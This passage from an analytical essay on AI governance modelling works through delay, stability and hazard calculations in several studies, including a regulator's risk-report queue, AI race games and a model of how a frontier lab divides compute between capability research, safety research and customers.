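The team considers amplification even more important than speed. The public may react more strongly than an incident seems to justify because people misunderstand it, want to punish someone, or sensibly conclude that worse is coming. Politicians may also do more than voters demand. In the example, one step would have to multiply pressure by 4.2 to offset the losses in the other four. Amplification also applies to false alarms, and it has another drawback only when the response is late.

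### The capacity-and-limiter model

The team also built a much smaller model of when a response can stop a self-reinforcing process. In it, a "limiter" holds back a growing "capacity". The equations below are reconstructed from the team's verbal description.

Let K be capacity, L the limiter and G = K − L the gap between them. The gap drives both:

dK/dt = aG and dL/dt = cG

Here a is the rate at which capacity that nothing restrains produces more capacity, and c is the rate at which the gap turns into restraint. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

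dG/dt = (a − c)G, so G = G₀e^((a − c)t)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. There are three possible outcomes:

- If c is less than a, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially.
- If c equals a, the gap stays constant and capacity grows by aG₀ a year, in a straight line.
- If c is greater than a, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off at K₀ + aG₀/(c − a), where K₀ is capacity at the start.

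These are the outcomes that Petillo and colleagues report for a ratio c/a below, equal to and above 1. They add that all other variables change only the scale of the graph, which is consistent with the equations. At a given ratio, doubling both rates makes everything happen twice as fast, and doubling the starting values doubles the height of the curve. A version in which all of capacity drives growth, instead of only the gap, would not reproduce the reported outcomes because capacity would grow exponentially at every ratio.

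Capacity can level off and still be unsafe. If the limiter starts at zero, capacity ends at twice its starting value when c/a is 2, but at eleven times that value when c/a is 1.1. In the second case, a capacity that started at 0.1 would level off at 1.1, which is beyond AGI on the team's scale.

The losses along the chain reduce c. If a is 0.7 per year, unrestrained capacity doubles in about a year. If c would be 1.4 with no losses, a chain that passes on 17 percent of the pressure lowers it to 0.24, which is below a, so capacity grows exponentially. To get c above 0.7, each of the five steps would have to pass on more than 87 percent of the pressure it receives. This supports the team's emphasis on amplification, but only in a model where the limiter responds immediately.

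### Adding a delay to the limiter

The small model as described has no delay. The calculations in this part extend it and are not the team's work. If the limiter responds to the gap as it was τ years ago, the equation becomes

dG/dt = aG(t) − cG(t − τ)

At the boundary between settling and instability, the gap swings up and down with constant size. Substituting such a swing, G = e^(iωt), and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions: c cos(ωτ) = a and c sin(ωτ) = ω. Squaring and adding them gives ω = √(c² − a²). The gap therefore settles only if c is greater than a and

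τ < arccos(a/c)/√(c² − a²)

This matches an exact theorem that *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) credits to the mathematician Hayes. With a = 0.7 and c = 1.4, arccos(a/c) is 1.047 and √(c² − a²) is 1.212. Dividing the first by the second gives a limit of 0.86 years, or a little over ten months.

The table shows the gap on either side of this limit. The gap starts at 1 and the limiter at zero, with no earlier pressure still to take effect.

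| Year | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.17 | −1.21 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −2.88 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −1.46 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.19 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.21 |

With a one-year delay, the gap doubles before the limiter acts. The limiter catches up in the middle of year 3 (between the rows for years 2 and 3), but it keeps growing because it is still responding to the previous year's large gap. When the gap is negative, restraint exceeds capacity, and capacity shrinks. The limiter then also loosens too late, and each swing is larger than the last.

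A stronger response holds capacity at a lower level but tolerates less delay:

| c (with a = 0.7) | Capacity levels off at | Longest delay before swings grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 11 times its start | 16 months |
| 1.05 | 3 times | 13 months |
| 1.4 | 2 times | 10 months |
| 3.5 | 1.25 times | 5 months |

The other drawback of amplification is that a government that reacts more forcefully to old information overshoots further, so amplified pressure needs a faster chain from harm to regulation. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* derives the same trade-off for an institution that punishes rule-breaking. The more sharply the institution responds, the shorter the delay at which the population becomes unstable.

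No choice of c raises the limit above 1/a, which is 17 months here. The 30-month chain is therefore too slow at any strength of response. It could work only if a were below 0.4, meaning that unrestrained capacity took at least 21 months to double.

These limits apply to a fixed lag, which is the worst case. Bernard and Crauste prove that if the gap settles with a fixed lag, it also settles with any delay of the same average length that is more spread out. With a = 0.7 and c = 1.4, the limit is 0.86 years for a fixed lag, about 1.0 years for a chain of three equal stages, and 1.43 years for a first-order delay.

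The swings also depend on the assumption that everything in the model can fall as well as rise. In the equations the swings grow forever, which no real quantity can do. *Delayed Repression* includes natural upper and lower bounds and proves that the swings just past the critical delay stay limited in size. For AI, the bigger problem is that capacity may not be able to shrink. The pausing-AI team notes that developers can hardly take back a model they have released openly. Suppose that capacity never falls and no government loosens its rules. Capacity then stops growing for good when the limiter first catches up, at 2.2 times its starting value with a half-year delay and 3.5 times with a one-year delay, compared with 2 times without any delay. In this version, 0.86 years is no longer a threshold. Final capacity keeps rising with the delay until, at about 3.8 years, the limiter never catches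 up and capacity grows exponentially, even though c is twice a.

A single incident changes the size of the gap but not a, c or τ, so it cannot move any of these limits. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026), which models how public trust and AI controversies affect each other, makes the same distinction: a controversy shifts the state of the system, but only a change in the parameters takes it across the stability boundary. In practice a scandal may change the parameters too, for instance if it leads a government to set up a permanent reporting office that shortens τ. A modeller has to add this effect as a separate rule, which is hard with a smooth incident rate because it contains no single event to trigger the change.

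### The objection about false precision

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting exact numbers on poorly understood ideas makes those ideas look settled. A graph of "public grievance" looks as precise as a graph of temperature, although no instrument measures grievance.

Petillo and colleagues reply that modellers can make a model specific without being confident in it. They found that making assumptions precise enough to calculate with showed them how little they knew, and their list of known unknowns grew as they worked. They treat the diagram of causes as the main product and the simulated curves mostly as a consistency check. Anyone who thinks a result is wrong has to look for the faulty or missing link that produced it. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, a related forum essay, argues similarly that people with different unstated models misunderstand each other until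 someone makes the models explicit.

The reply is convincing about the people who build a model, but less so about those who see only the finished graph, because they did not go through the months of doubt behind it. The team lets users change the main settings, which helps, but changing them does not reveal a cause that the model omits.

In the consistency check, the team reconsidered the logic behind any outcome they found implausible. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but a model adjusted to fit its builders' intuitions is not independent evidence for those intuitions. The check would also tend to filter out surprising results, such as a response that makes matters worse because it comes too late.

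The team did no sensitivity analysis, which would have tested which results survive under many different settings, citing lack of time and the limits of its software. It says that results which need very precise settings would be a sign of a modelling error. The three outcomes of the small model do not need such a test, because they follow from the algebra. But the team also suggests that transparency and the speed of response to incidents are among the "highest-leverage governance variables" in the full model. This is a plausible reading of the diagram, but it is untested, because leverage here means how much the result changes when one variable changes, which is what a sensitivity analysis measures.

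## Letting delays arise from individual actors and backlogs

In the models discussed so far, the modeller chose the length of each delay. A modeller can instead simulate individual reports, companies or officials, give each a rule, and measure how long the response takes. The delay then results from the simulation and changes with staffing, workload or behaviour. The drawback is that the rules are often as much of a guess as the delay would have been.

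### A queue of risk reports

In the supervision model of Cebrian and colleagues, the overloaded authority receives reports about general-purpose AI models from ordinary users (the "community"), organised public tests ("crowdsourced") and experts. The number of reports each month varies randomly around a fixed average. Each report has a required staff effort, a potential damage, and an accessibility between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it.

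| Source | Reports per month | Average cost | Share of all work | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 25 | 5.1 | 35% | 50 |
| Crowdsourced | 12 | 8.8 | 29% | 200 |
| Experts | 5 | 25.7 | 36% | 1,000 |

The averages are calculated from the distributions in the paper, assuming that damage follows the form of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero, as in Python's NumPy library. The average over all 42 reports is 206, close to the 205 that the simulation produced when it picked reports at random. The paper's supplement lists smaller damage scales for crowdsourced and expert reports, which would give an average of only 132, so anyone rebuilding the model should use the values in the main text.

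Each run lasts 15 months. The authority measures its workload for the first three months, and its monthly capacity is then half the average it observed, or about 181 units of effort. Cebrian and colleagues set capacity below the workload so that the authority would have to choose what to work on. They cite the backlogs of European data-protection authorities as a parallel, but the 50 percent figure is not a measurement.

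Waiting times in the model result from the backlog instead of being entered as inputs. Suppose the authority handles reports in order of arrival and each requires the same resources. If 42 reports arrive and the authority closes 21 each month, the backlog grows by 21 a month. After 12 months it holds 252 reports, which take another 12 months to clear. A report that arrives in month 12 therefore waits about 12 months, and one that arrives in month 6 waits about six. If the authority closes no cases during its three months of measurement, each wait is three months longer.

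More generally, if capacity is a share k of the inflow, a report that arrives after t months waits t(1 − k)/k months. A report arriving in month 12 waits 36 months at a capacity of 25 percent, three months at 80 percent and about six weeks at 90 percent. Raising capacity from 50 to 80 percent takes 60 percent more staff and cuts the wait by three quarters. A constant delay cannot reproduce these waits because they grow over time, by a month every month at 50 percent capacity.

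The simulation keeps the inflow of reports flat, although the same paper shows recorded AI incidents rising from about 20 a month in 2018 to more than 500 by late 2023. If reports doubled over the first year and capacity stayed the same, the wait in month 12 would be almost 23 months.

### Choosing which reports to handle

Cebrian and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each of four ways of choosing reports: order of arrival, random choice, highest priority first, and priority combined with coverage of different types of risk. The priority score is log(1 + accessibility × damage). The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages, assuming the authority uses its whole capacity.

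| Selection | Average cost | Average damage | Reports per month | Damage addressed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 8.6 | 181 | 21 | 3,800 |
| Random | 8.2 | 205 | 22 | 4,500 |
| Priority | 11.2 | 559 | 16 | 9,000 |
| Priority and diversity | 9.7 | 458 | 19 | 8,600 |

Under priority selection, the average report carries about three times as much damage as under order of arrival. But these reports take more work, so the authority closes fewer of them, and the advantage in damage addressed per month is closer to 2.4 to 1. Adding diversity reduces the damage addressed by only about 5 percent, proportionally much less than the drop from 559 to 458.

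These averages are noisy because a few very large expert reports dominate the totals. The distribution they are drawn from has infinite variance, so even 100 runs do not give a precise average. The order-of-arrival and random-choice policies both ignore damage, so the gap between 181 and 205 is mostly chance. The priority policy even appears to address more damage than the 8,650 units that arrive in an average month.

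Still, half the necessary staff can deal with most of the damage if they handle the most severe reports first. The backlog then grows by about 26 reports a month, instead of 21 when reports are handled in order of arrival, so its length is a poor measure of harmful delay. An average waiting time would describe neither the severe reports, which get attention almost at once, nor the mild ones, which may wait forever.

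This result depends on the authority knowing how dangerous each reported flaw is as soon as the report arrives, without having to investigate. In practice, that investigation may be most of the work. If so, reports queue up before anyone can prioritize them, and severe cases wait with the rest.

The printed formula for priority selection also does not match the published results, which matters to anyone rebuilding the model. The formula maximises the total priority score within the month's capacity, which would favour low-cost reports. But the published average cost is higher under this policy than under any other, so the program probably just takes the highest scores first.

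### How handled reports change later ones

In an extension, the authority's choices affect who reports and which risks occur. Each source has an incentive level I, which changes every month:

I(t + 1) = I(t) + γ(π − β)I(t), kept between 0.5 and 1.5

Here π is the share of the source's reports that the authority processes, β is the share the source expects it to process, and γ is the speed of adjustment. Suppose γ is 0.1 and every source expects half its reports to be processed. If the authority processes 90 percent of expert reports, the experts' incentive grows by 4 percent a month and reaches the upper limit after about ten months. If it processes 20 percent of community reports, the users' incentive falls by 3 percent a month and is down by 37 percent after 15 months.

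The second equation covers how often each type of risk occurs. Cebrian and colleagues write it as a reduction followed by a recovery, which combine into

O(t + 1) = O(t) − gM + r, kept between a lower and an upper limit

where M is the number of processed reports about that risk, g is the reduction each one brings, and r is the monthly recovery. The risk stays level only when M equals r/g. If g is 0.02 and r is 0.06 (again invented values), three processed reports a month hold it steady. Four a month push it down to its lower limit and two let it climb to its upper limit. The climb is slow, however. A risk that starts at 0.5 would take 25 months to reach 1, so a 15-month run would miss most of the consequence of handling one report too few.

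In the published run, expert incentives rise while those of the other two sources fall. Security and alignment risks decline, but problems with user experience and content moderation return. In the model, only community reports cover those two problems, so if discouraged users stop reporting, the authority may receive fewer reports about a problem that is growing. The way the authority handled its backlog would then have lengthened the recognition delay.

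### The test on ChatGPT conversations

Cebrian and colleagues also applied the selection rules to WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to April 2024. They treated each of the 152,296 conversations with toxic content as a risk report. They used a text classifier's toxicity scores to set each report's cost and damage, and the number of turns to set its accessibility. New reports arrived for 12 months, and the simulation then continued until the backlog was empty. Under priority selection, the simulation processed reports with high cost and damage early, and the average cost and damage of processed reports fell over time. When it processed reports in order of arrival, these averages stayed roughly level.

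This shows that the sorting works on messier data, but a sorted list produces that pattern almost by definition. Nobody had sent these conversations to an authority, so the test cannot show how long real cases wait or whether handling them reduces later harm. The toxicity scores also cap damage at 500, while in the main simulation 1 percent of the reports chosen by priority exceeded 6,000. Prioritizing reports has less benefit without such extremes. In a further test on 10,165 annotated chats, processed cases had an average priority score of 0.63 with priority selection and 0.57 without it.

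The model is a queue of cases with some feedback, not a full agent-based model. Reports have individual properties but do not make decisions. The model represents each group of reporters as a single rate and does not include AI companies. The only delay that emerges is the wait before the authority attends to a report. Once the authority processes the report, the fix follows with no delay in decision, implementation or effect beyond the monthly time step.

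### How the length of a race changes the effect of regulation

An older line of work does model companies' decisions. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because others copy whoever does well. Pairs of teams from a population of 100 race through W rounds of development towards a dominant AI system. A careful team pays 1 unit per round for safety precautions, while a careless team skips them and works 1.5 times as fast. The two share 4 units of income per round according to speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000.

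A team that is always careless has a probability p of a disaster that destroys its gains. In each round there is also some probability that someone detects its carelessness, and it then loses that round's income. (The model includes a further strategy, careful until the rival stops being careful, which the calculations here leave out.)

The table shows a team's average payoff per round, calculated from the published formulas with a 40 percent disaster risk and a 50 percent detection probability.

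| Situation | Race of 100 rounds | Race of 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams careful | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Both teams careless | 45.9 | 0.9 |
| Careful team against a careless one | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Careless team against a careful one | 90.7 | 0.7 |

In the short race, both teams do better if both are careful, but a careless team facing a careful one almost doubles its payoff and leaves its rival with almost nothing. Carelessness therefore spreads, and a rule that enforces precautions would make everyone better off. In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so a careless team does worse whether its rival is careful or careless, and teams are careful without a rule.

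For short races, the boundaries follow from the prize alone. If s is the speed of a careless team and B is the prize, two careful teams each earn B/(2W) per round, and two careless teams each earn (1 − p)sB/(2W). Everyone is therefore better off careful if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. The strategy that spreads is the one that earns more against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. Over the two pairings, a careless team earns (1 − p) times 3sB/(2W) and a careful team earns B/(2W), so care spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, the two limits are 33 and 78 percent. Regulation helps between these limits. Above 78 percent it is unnecessary, and below 33 percent it slows down teams whose speed is worth the risk. With more than two teams in a race, regulation helps over a wider range of p, because at least one team is more likely to be careless.

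In this model, supervision can do harm when the race is long. With a 10 percent risk of disaster and a constant 50 percent chance of detection, two careless teams would earn about 1.36 per round, compared with 1.0 for two careful ones, but more teams become careful because they fear detection. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

That conclusion cannot be carried over to risks that fall mainly on outsiders, because "welfare" here is the average payoff of the racing teams and the public is not in the model. A disaster wipes out the careless team's own gains and, in an extension, also harms its competitors. The model also makes supervision weak in a short race, because a team that is caught loses income but never the prize. Han and colleagues find that the short-race result holds even if the team loses its income from all later rounds. The result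 does not cover an authority that could disqualify a team.

The model measures time in rounds but has no response delay. Detection works from the first round, and nobody introduces a rule partway through. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, summarises later versions in which the race ends after each round with a fixed probability, which makes it easy to add a late rule. In this extension, which is not Han's, if the average race lasts 100 rounds, a rule that arrives after 30 rounds is too late in 26 percent of races, and one that arrives after 100 rounds is too late in 63 percent. Whether a delay is long or short therefore depends on the length of the race.

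The later work also tests remedies. When the simulated teams always punished risk-takers by slowing them down, which also slowed the punishers somewhat, they stifled useful innovation wherever the gain from speed outweighed the risk. Voluntary but binding safety agreements, with penalties only for teams that signed and then broke them, avoided this problem. Han warns that badly timed regulation can do harm, and that the data needed to judge the risk are usually missing early on, when the decision matters.

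### Regulators who respond late

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the largest effects of regulation may appear long after implementation, because regulated companies learn and reorganise. To show this, a simulation needs a regulator that reacts and companies that adapt to it.

*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* has both, but only the adaptation emerges. The institution's delay is a fixed number of steps, which the modeller sets. For a simplified version of the model, the paper derives the longest delay at which the population stays stable:

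π/(2ka · x(1 − x)(1 − a/C))

In this formula, k is how sharply the institution responds, a is the gain from breaking the rules, C is the punishment, and x is the share of rule-breakers at which the two balance. With k = 10, a = 2, C = 7 and x = 0.63, the limit is 0.47 time units.

In the full simulation, learning agents cope better with delay than purely reactive ones because they remember earlier punishments and are slower to exploit a lull. Runaway occurred in 66 percent of runs with learning agents at a delay of 20 steps, compared with 96 percent of runs with reactive agents at a delay of eight. A run counts as runaway if the share of radical agents passes 40 percent at any point in its second half. The term is a strong one for this outcome, since their average share over that half never exceeded 30 percent.

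*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) places the delay in the regulator's information. In each simulated market, 80 firms learn over 240 periods how close they can go to a legal threshold. The study compares fixed rules with regulators that adjust the threshold and the number of audits as harm rises or firms cluster just below the limit. One design adds random audit margins and a safeguard that responds to a noisy, partly delayed measure of harm. The information delay is again an assumption, but how far firms exploit it depends on what they learn. Unlike a fixed S-curve, such a model can therefore produce a rule that works at first and then becomes less effective.

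### Language models in the place of officials and firms

When nobody knows what rule an official would follow, a modeller can let a language model decide, or use human players in a game. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers over 40 monthly rounds. Language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the consumers and the media.

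Some delays are built into the model. Developers' budgets take effect as a three-month average, so a sudden change has one-third of its effect in the first month and its full effect by the third. The regulator has to pause between interventions, and its measures reach developers at the start of the next month. Other delays emerge as the simulation runs. In a run that the paper describes in detail, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share within one month because of a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. The five-month delay was not an input, though the compulsory pauses may explain part of it.

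This is probably the closest that the recent simulations come to an emergent regulatory delay, but it comes from a single run in a study of a different question, whether benchmark designers should keep their test questions secret. Dave and colleagues use the simulation to generate hypotheses and do not claim that it predicts real markets. To learn anything about delay from it, someone would have to repeat the incident many times with different models and instructions and check whether the five-month delay recurs.

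*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models time in more detail. Over 100 rounds covering 300 days, a language model decides for 300 firms whether to use AI and whether to insure against its failures. The study compares three runs that include insurance with three matching runs that do not. At the end, 84 percent of firms use AI in the runs with insurance, compared with 75 percent in the runs without it. Bankruptcies average 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without.

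The insurance has no start-up delay, since it is available either from the first day or never, and insurers settle claims in the same round as the loss. Its effect on adoption is largest before the end of the run. The adoption gap between the versions with and without insurance averages about 29 percentage points over the whole run but is only 9 at the end, because uninsured firms catch up. Ending the run earlier could therefore make insurance look better, whereas it would make a slow law look worse. Insurance does not lower AI risk, because the underlying failures are the same in both versions and it only pays for some of the losses.

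One delay arises from the firms' contracts, without any modeller having set it. Firms can change AI supplier only when a contract expires, and the average contract lasts about 170 days without insurance and 198 with it. Even then, about 95 percent of the firms that renew keep their supplier. A rule that made a dangerous supplier less attractive would therefore take many months to move its customers elsewhere.

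The delay in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) is entirely an assumption. The study simulates hospitals' AI agents, such as programs that schedule patients or watch for sepsis, over six monthly steps. These programs fail at random but do not choose a strategy. The proposed governance system works at 50 percent of full effectiveness in the first month and rises along a preset curve to 97 percent in the sixth.

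Unlike most of these studies, Prakash and colleagues test other curves. By month 6, the normal curve brings incidents down to 0.111 per agent per month, while a programme that stalls at 74 percent effectiveness reaches only 0.186. They conclude that stalling erases about 80 percent of the benefit, but their own figures imply a loss of roughly 45 percent. They report that the normal curve cuts incidents by 60 percent, which puts the rate without governance at about 0.28. A slow programme that reaches 72 percent effectiveness in month 6 has almost the same incident rate as the stalled one, 0.198. The slow programme may still be improving, but a six-month horizon is too short to show the difference.

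*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) does not simulate the passage of time. A language model rewrites short stories, set about five years ahead, as if a package of policies were in force, and then scores how much less severe and widespread the harm has become. The scores imitate the judgement of lay people, so they measure perceived harm reduction. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best packages, searches more than two billion combinations for political manipulation alone. Each generation is a round of this search rather than a year, and the population is made up of policy packages, with no people or firms.

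The method weighs harm reduction against cost and public support, but it has no term for when a policy starts or how long it takes to work. Two of the candidate measures are disclosure of AI use by news publishers and stronger digital literacy teaching in schools. Publishers could begin within weeks, but teaching a generation of pupils takes years. Barnett and colleagues give the school measure a higher cost, but a package that contains it has its full effect in the rewritten story unless the language model happens to account for how much could change in five years.

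## Why a measure can do little at first and much later

In simulations of AI risk, a governance measure often has little effect in the first years of a run and a large effect in the last years. Any of three causes can produce this pattern. The measure may start late. Its effect may accumulate, as when each year of safety research builds on earlier findings. Or the risk itself may grow, so that the same percentage cut removes more risk each year.

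### An example with all three causes

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly hazard of a catastrophe starts at 0.5 percent and doubles every year. A gradual measure starts at year 2 and then cuts the hazard by the proportion 1 − e^(−0.3(t − 2)), where t is the year. An immediate measure halves the hazard from the first day and never gets stronger. The last two columns give the hazard each measure averts, in percentage points per year.

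| Year | Baseline hazard | Cut by the gradual measure | Averted by the gradual measure | Averted by the immediate halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 4% | 26% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8% | 45% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 16% | 59% | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 32% | 70% | 22.4 | 16.0 |

Between years 3 and 6, the hazard averted by the gradual measure rises almost 22-fold. The baseline grows by a factor of 8 over that period, and the measure becomes 2.7 times stronger. The late start explains why the measure averts nothing at first, but it has little effect on the result at year 6. If the measure had begun at year 0, it would avert 26.7 points at year 6 instead of 22.4.

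The immediate halving also averts more hazard later, even though it has no delay. It averts a quarter of a point at the start and 16 points at year 6 because the baseline hazard grows. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the measure needs years to work. Dividing the averted hazard by the baseline hazard corrects for this growth. The halving then averts 50 percent of the hazard in every year. The gradual measure averts nothing until year 2 and a growing share after that, which reflects both its late start and its accumulation.

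Changing the end date can reverse the ranking of the two measures. By year 4, the probability that a catastrophe has happened is 10.3 percent in the baseline run, 7.9 percent with the gradual measure and 5.3 percent with the immediate halving. By year 6, the figures are 36.5, 19.4 and 20.3 percent, so the probability is now slightly lower with the gradual measure than with the immediate one.

The change in probability can also understate a measure's effect, because probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent. Halving the cumulative hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most 25 percentage points, when the baseline probability is 75 percent. In the example, the immediate halving lowers the probability by 24 points at year 8 but by only 2 points at year 10. The measure still halves the hazard at year 10, but by then a catastrophe is almost certain with or without it. A modeller comparing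 two dates or two baselines should therefore report the percentage cut in cumulative hazard alongside the change in probability.

The gradual measure's curve has the same formula as a first-order delay with an average of 3.3 years. It could describe companies that comply one after another, or a stock of knowledge that grows by 0.3 a year and multiplies the hazard by e^(−stock). The graph is the same in both cases, but if the government repealed the measure, companies would gradually stop complying and the cut in the hazard would fade, while the knowledge would remain.

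### Gan's model of a frontier lab

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), Gan builds a stock of this second kind into a model of a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI systems. Gan asks who should give up computing power for safety research, and when. The paper shares its equations with Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026).

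The lab divides its computing power (compute) among three uses. A share x goes to capability research, a share s to safety research, and a share i to customers who pay to use the lab's models. Gan assumes that these shares are usually 50, 5 and 45 percent without regulation, an allocation called "full speed". For comparison, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

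Capability F runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. It grows according to

dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months. The function φ is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 because better models speed up the work on their successors. The square root means that halving the research share reduces the pace by 29 percent, not by half.

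Safety knowledge S starts at zero and grows according to

dS/dt = σ · (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

with σ = 0.0861 per month. Half of the learning at the usual share needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share doubles it.

Capability and knowledge together give the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

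The term h(F) is the danger of operating a model of capability F, which builds up for as long as the lab stays at that level. The term k(F) · dF/dt is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Knowledge, S, scales both down in the same proportion. At the usual safety share, S grows by 0.69 in about eight months, which halves the hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on competing labs, gives a factor of e^(−1.03) for a full year, so a year of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

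At full speed, the lab goes from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. The table follows from Gan's formulas.

| Month | Capability F | Hazard per month | Probability of catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 4% |
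| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.103 | 29% |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 75% |

Half of the capability gain and three quarters of the cumulative hazard occur in the last three months. If the hazard stayed at its final level of 1.20 for a month, the probability of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent.

Most of the danger comes late in the run, so almost any measure looks unimportant for the first year. A simulation that stopped at month 12 would miss 89 percent of the cumulative hazard. In this scenario, what the lab learns about safety at full speed also removes almost four fifths of the final hazard, which would be 5.6 per month without any safety knowledge. Half of that learning happens without dedicated compute.

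### Starting at month 0 or at month 12

Suppose a regulator makes the lab raise its safety share from 5 to 20 percent and take the extra compute from customers. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so the lab reaches each capability level on the same date as before. Quadrupling the safety share raises the speed of learning from σ to 1.5σ, so S grows by an extra 0.043 every month.

If the higher share begins at month 0, the extra knowledge at month 15 is 15 × 0.043 = 0.65, which lowers the hazard by 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48 percent. If the higher share begins at month 12, the extra knowledge at month 15 is 3 × 0.043 = 0.13, which lowers the hazard by about 12 percent.

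The next table applies Gan's equations to the whole 18 months, for cases Gan does not report. The last column shows customers' loss as a percentage of the value of the services they would have received over that period. Gan measures that value as the square root of customers' compute multiplied by model quality, with a small discount for later months.

| Months with a 20% safety share | Cut in hazard at month 15 | Probability of catastrophe | Services lost |
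|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| 0 to 18 | 48% | 51% | 18.4% |
| 0 to 12 | 40% | 57% | 7.8% |
| 12 to 18 | 12% | 69% | 10.5% |

The higher share does about three times as much good in the first 12 months as in the last six, and customers lose less. This is because the first period is twice as long and the knowledge from it is complete before the most dangerous months begin. A month of research at the start protects only slightly more than a month of research at month 12, because 89 percent of the cumulative hazard is still to come at that point.

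Customers lose less early on because each percentage point of compute provides them with less value then. Compute doubles every six months and the models keep getting better, so one percentage point provides 2.7 times as much value at month 12 as at month 0, and 8.6 times as much at month 18.

In Gan's model, new knowledge protects immediately, but a real lab would need time to turn a finding into a method and apply it to its models. If that took six months for the extra research, a higher share from month 0 would still help, but it would leave the probability of catastrophe at 60 percent instead of 51. A higher share from month 12 would have no effect, because its first results would arrive when the 18 months were over.

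### Gan's result for early-weighted safety research

When the total loss of customer services is capped, a constant share is not the best way to use that allowance. Gan compares different ways of using it, with a cap of 11.5 percent over the 18 months and capability research again untouched.

| Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
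| 25.8% until capability reaches 0.3, then 5% | 52% |
| Best schedule with twelve stages | 51% |

The best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research, lowers the share at each stage and returns to 5 percent when capability reaches one half, shortly after month 15. It provides the same protection as a constant 20 percent share, but customers give up only about five eighths as much. Most of the gain comes from a single switch from a high share to a low one, since capability reaches 0.3 at about month 12. A regulator could therefore get nearly the full benefit from a rule that sets just those two shares. If the lab may also slow its capability research, the probability falls by less than one additional percentage point at this level of sacrifice.

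If the full-speed probability is 25 percent instead of 75, the best schedule lowers it to 14 percent. That is a reduction of 11 points instead of 24, but the cumulative hazard falls by about 49 percent in both cases. Readers who think 75 percent is far too high can therefore still use the proportional result.

The results depend on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan sets σ by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause would lower it only to 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe under the best schedule is 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause would lower it to 30 percent, the probability under the best schedule is 43 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in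 units of hazard.

Gan also derives why the schedule should decline. Moving a point of compute from customers to safety becomes less attractive over time for three reasons, and their sizes at month 0 follow from the formula:

- Customers' compute grows, which makes the point more valuable to them by 5.5 percent a month after discounting.
- Better models make it more valuable to them by another 1.4 percent.
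- As the lab gets through part of the danger, less remains for new knowledge to protect against. This lowers the value of safety research by 0.7 percent a month.

At the start, the main reason to spend early is the low cost to customers. The third effect becomes large only near the end, when the lab gets through most of the danger within weeks.

Rising productivity in safety research could reverse the schedule. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and the trend may continue. In Gan's model, increasing safety research relative to customer use could be worthwhile only if productivity rose more than 3.2-fold over the 18 months. Even then it might not be, because productivity would also have to grow faster than the remaining danger shrinks.

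### What happens if safety knowledge does not last

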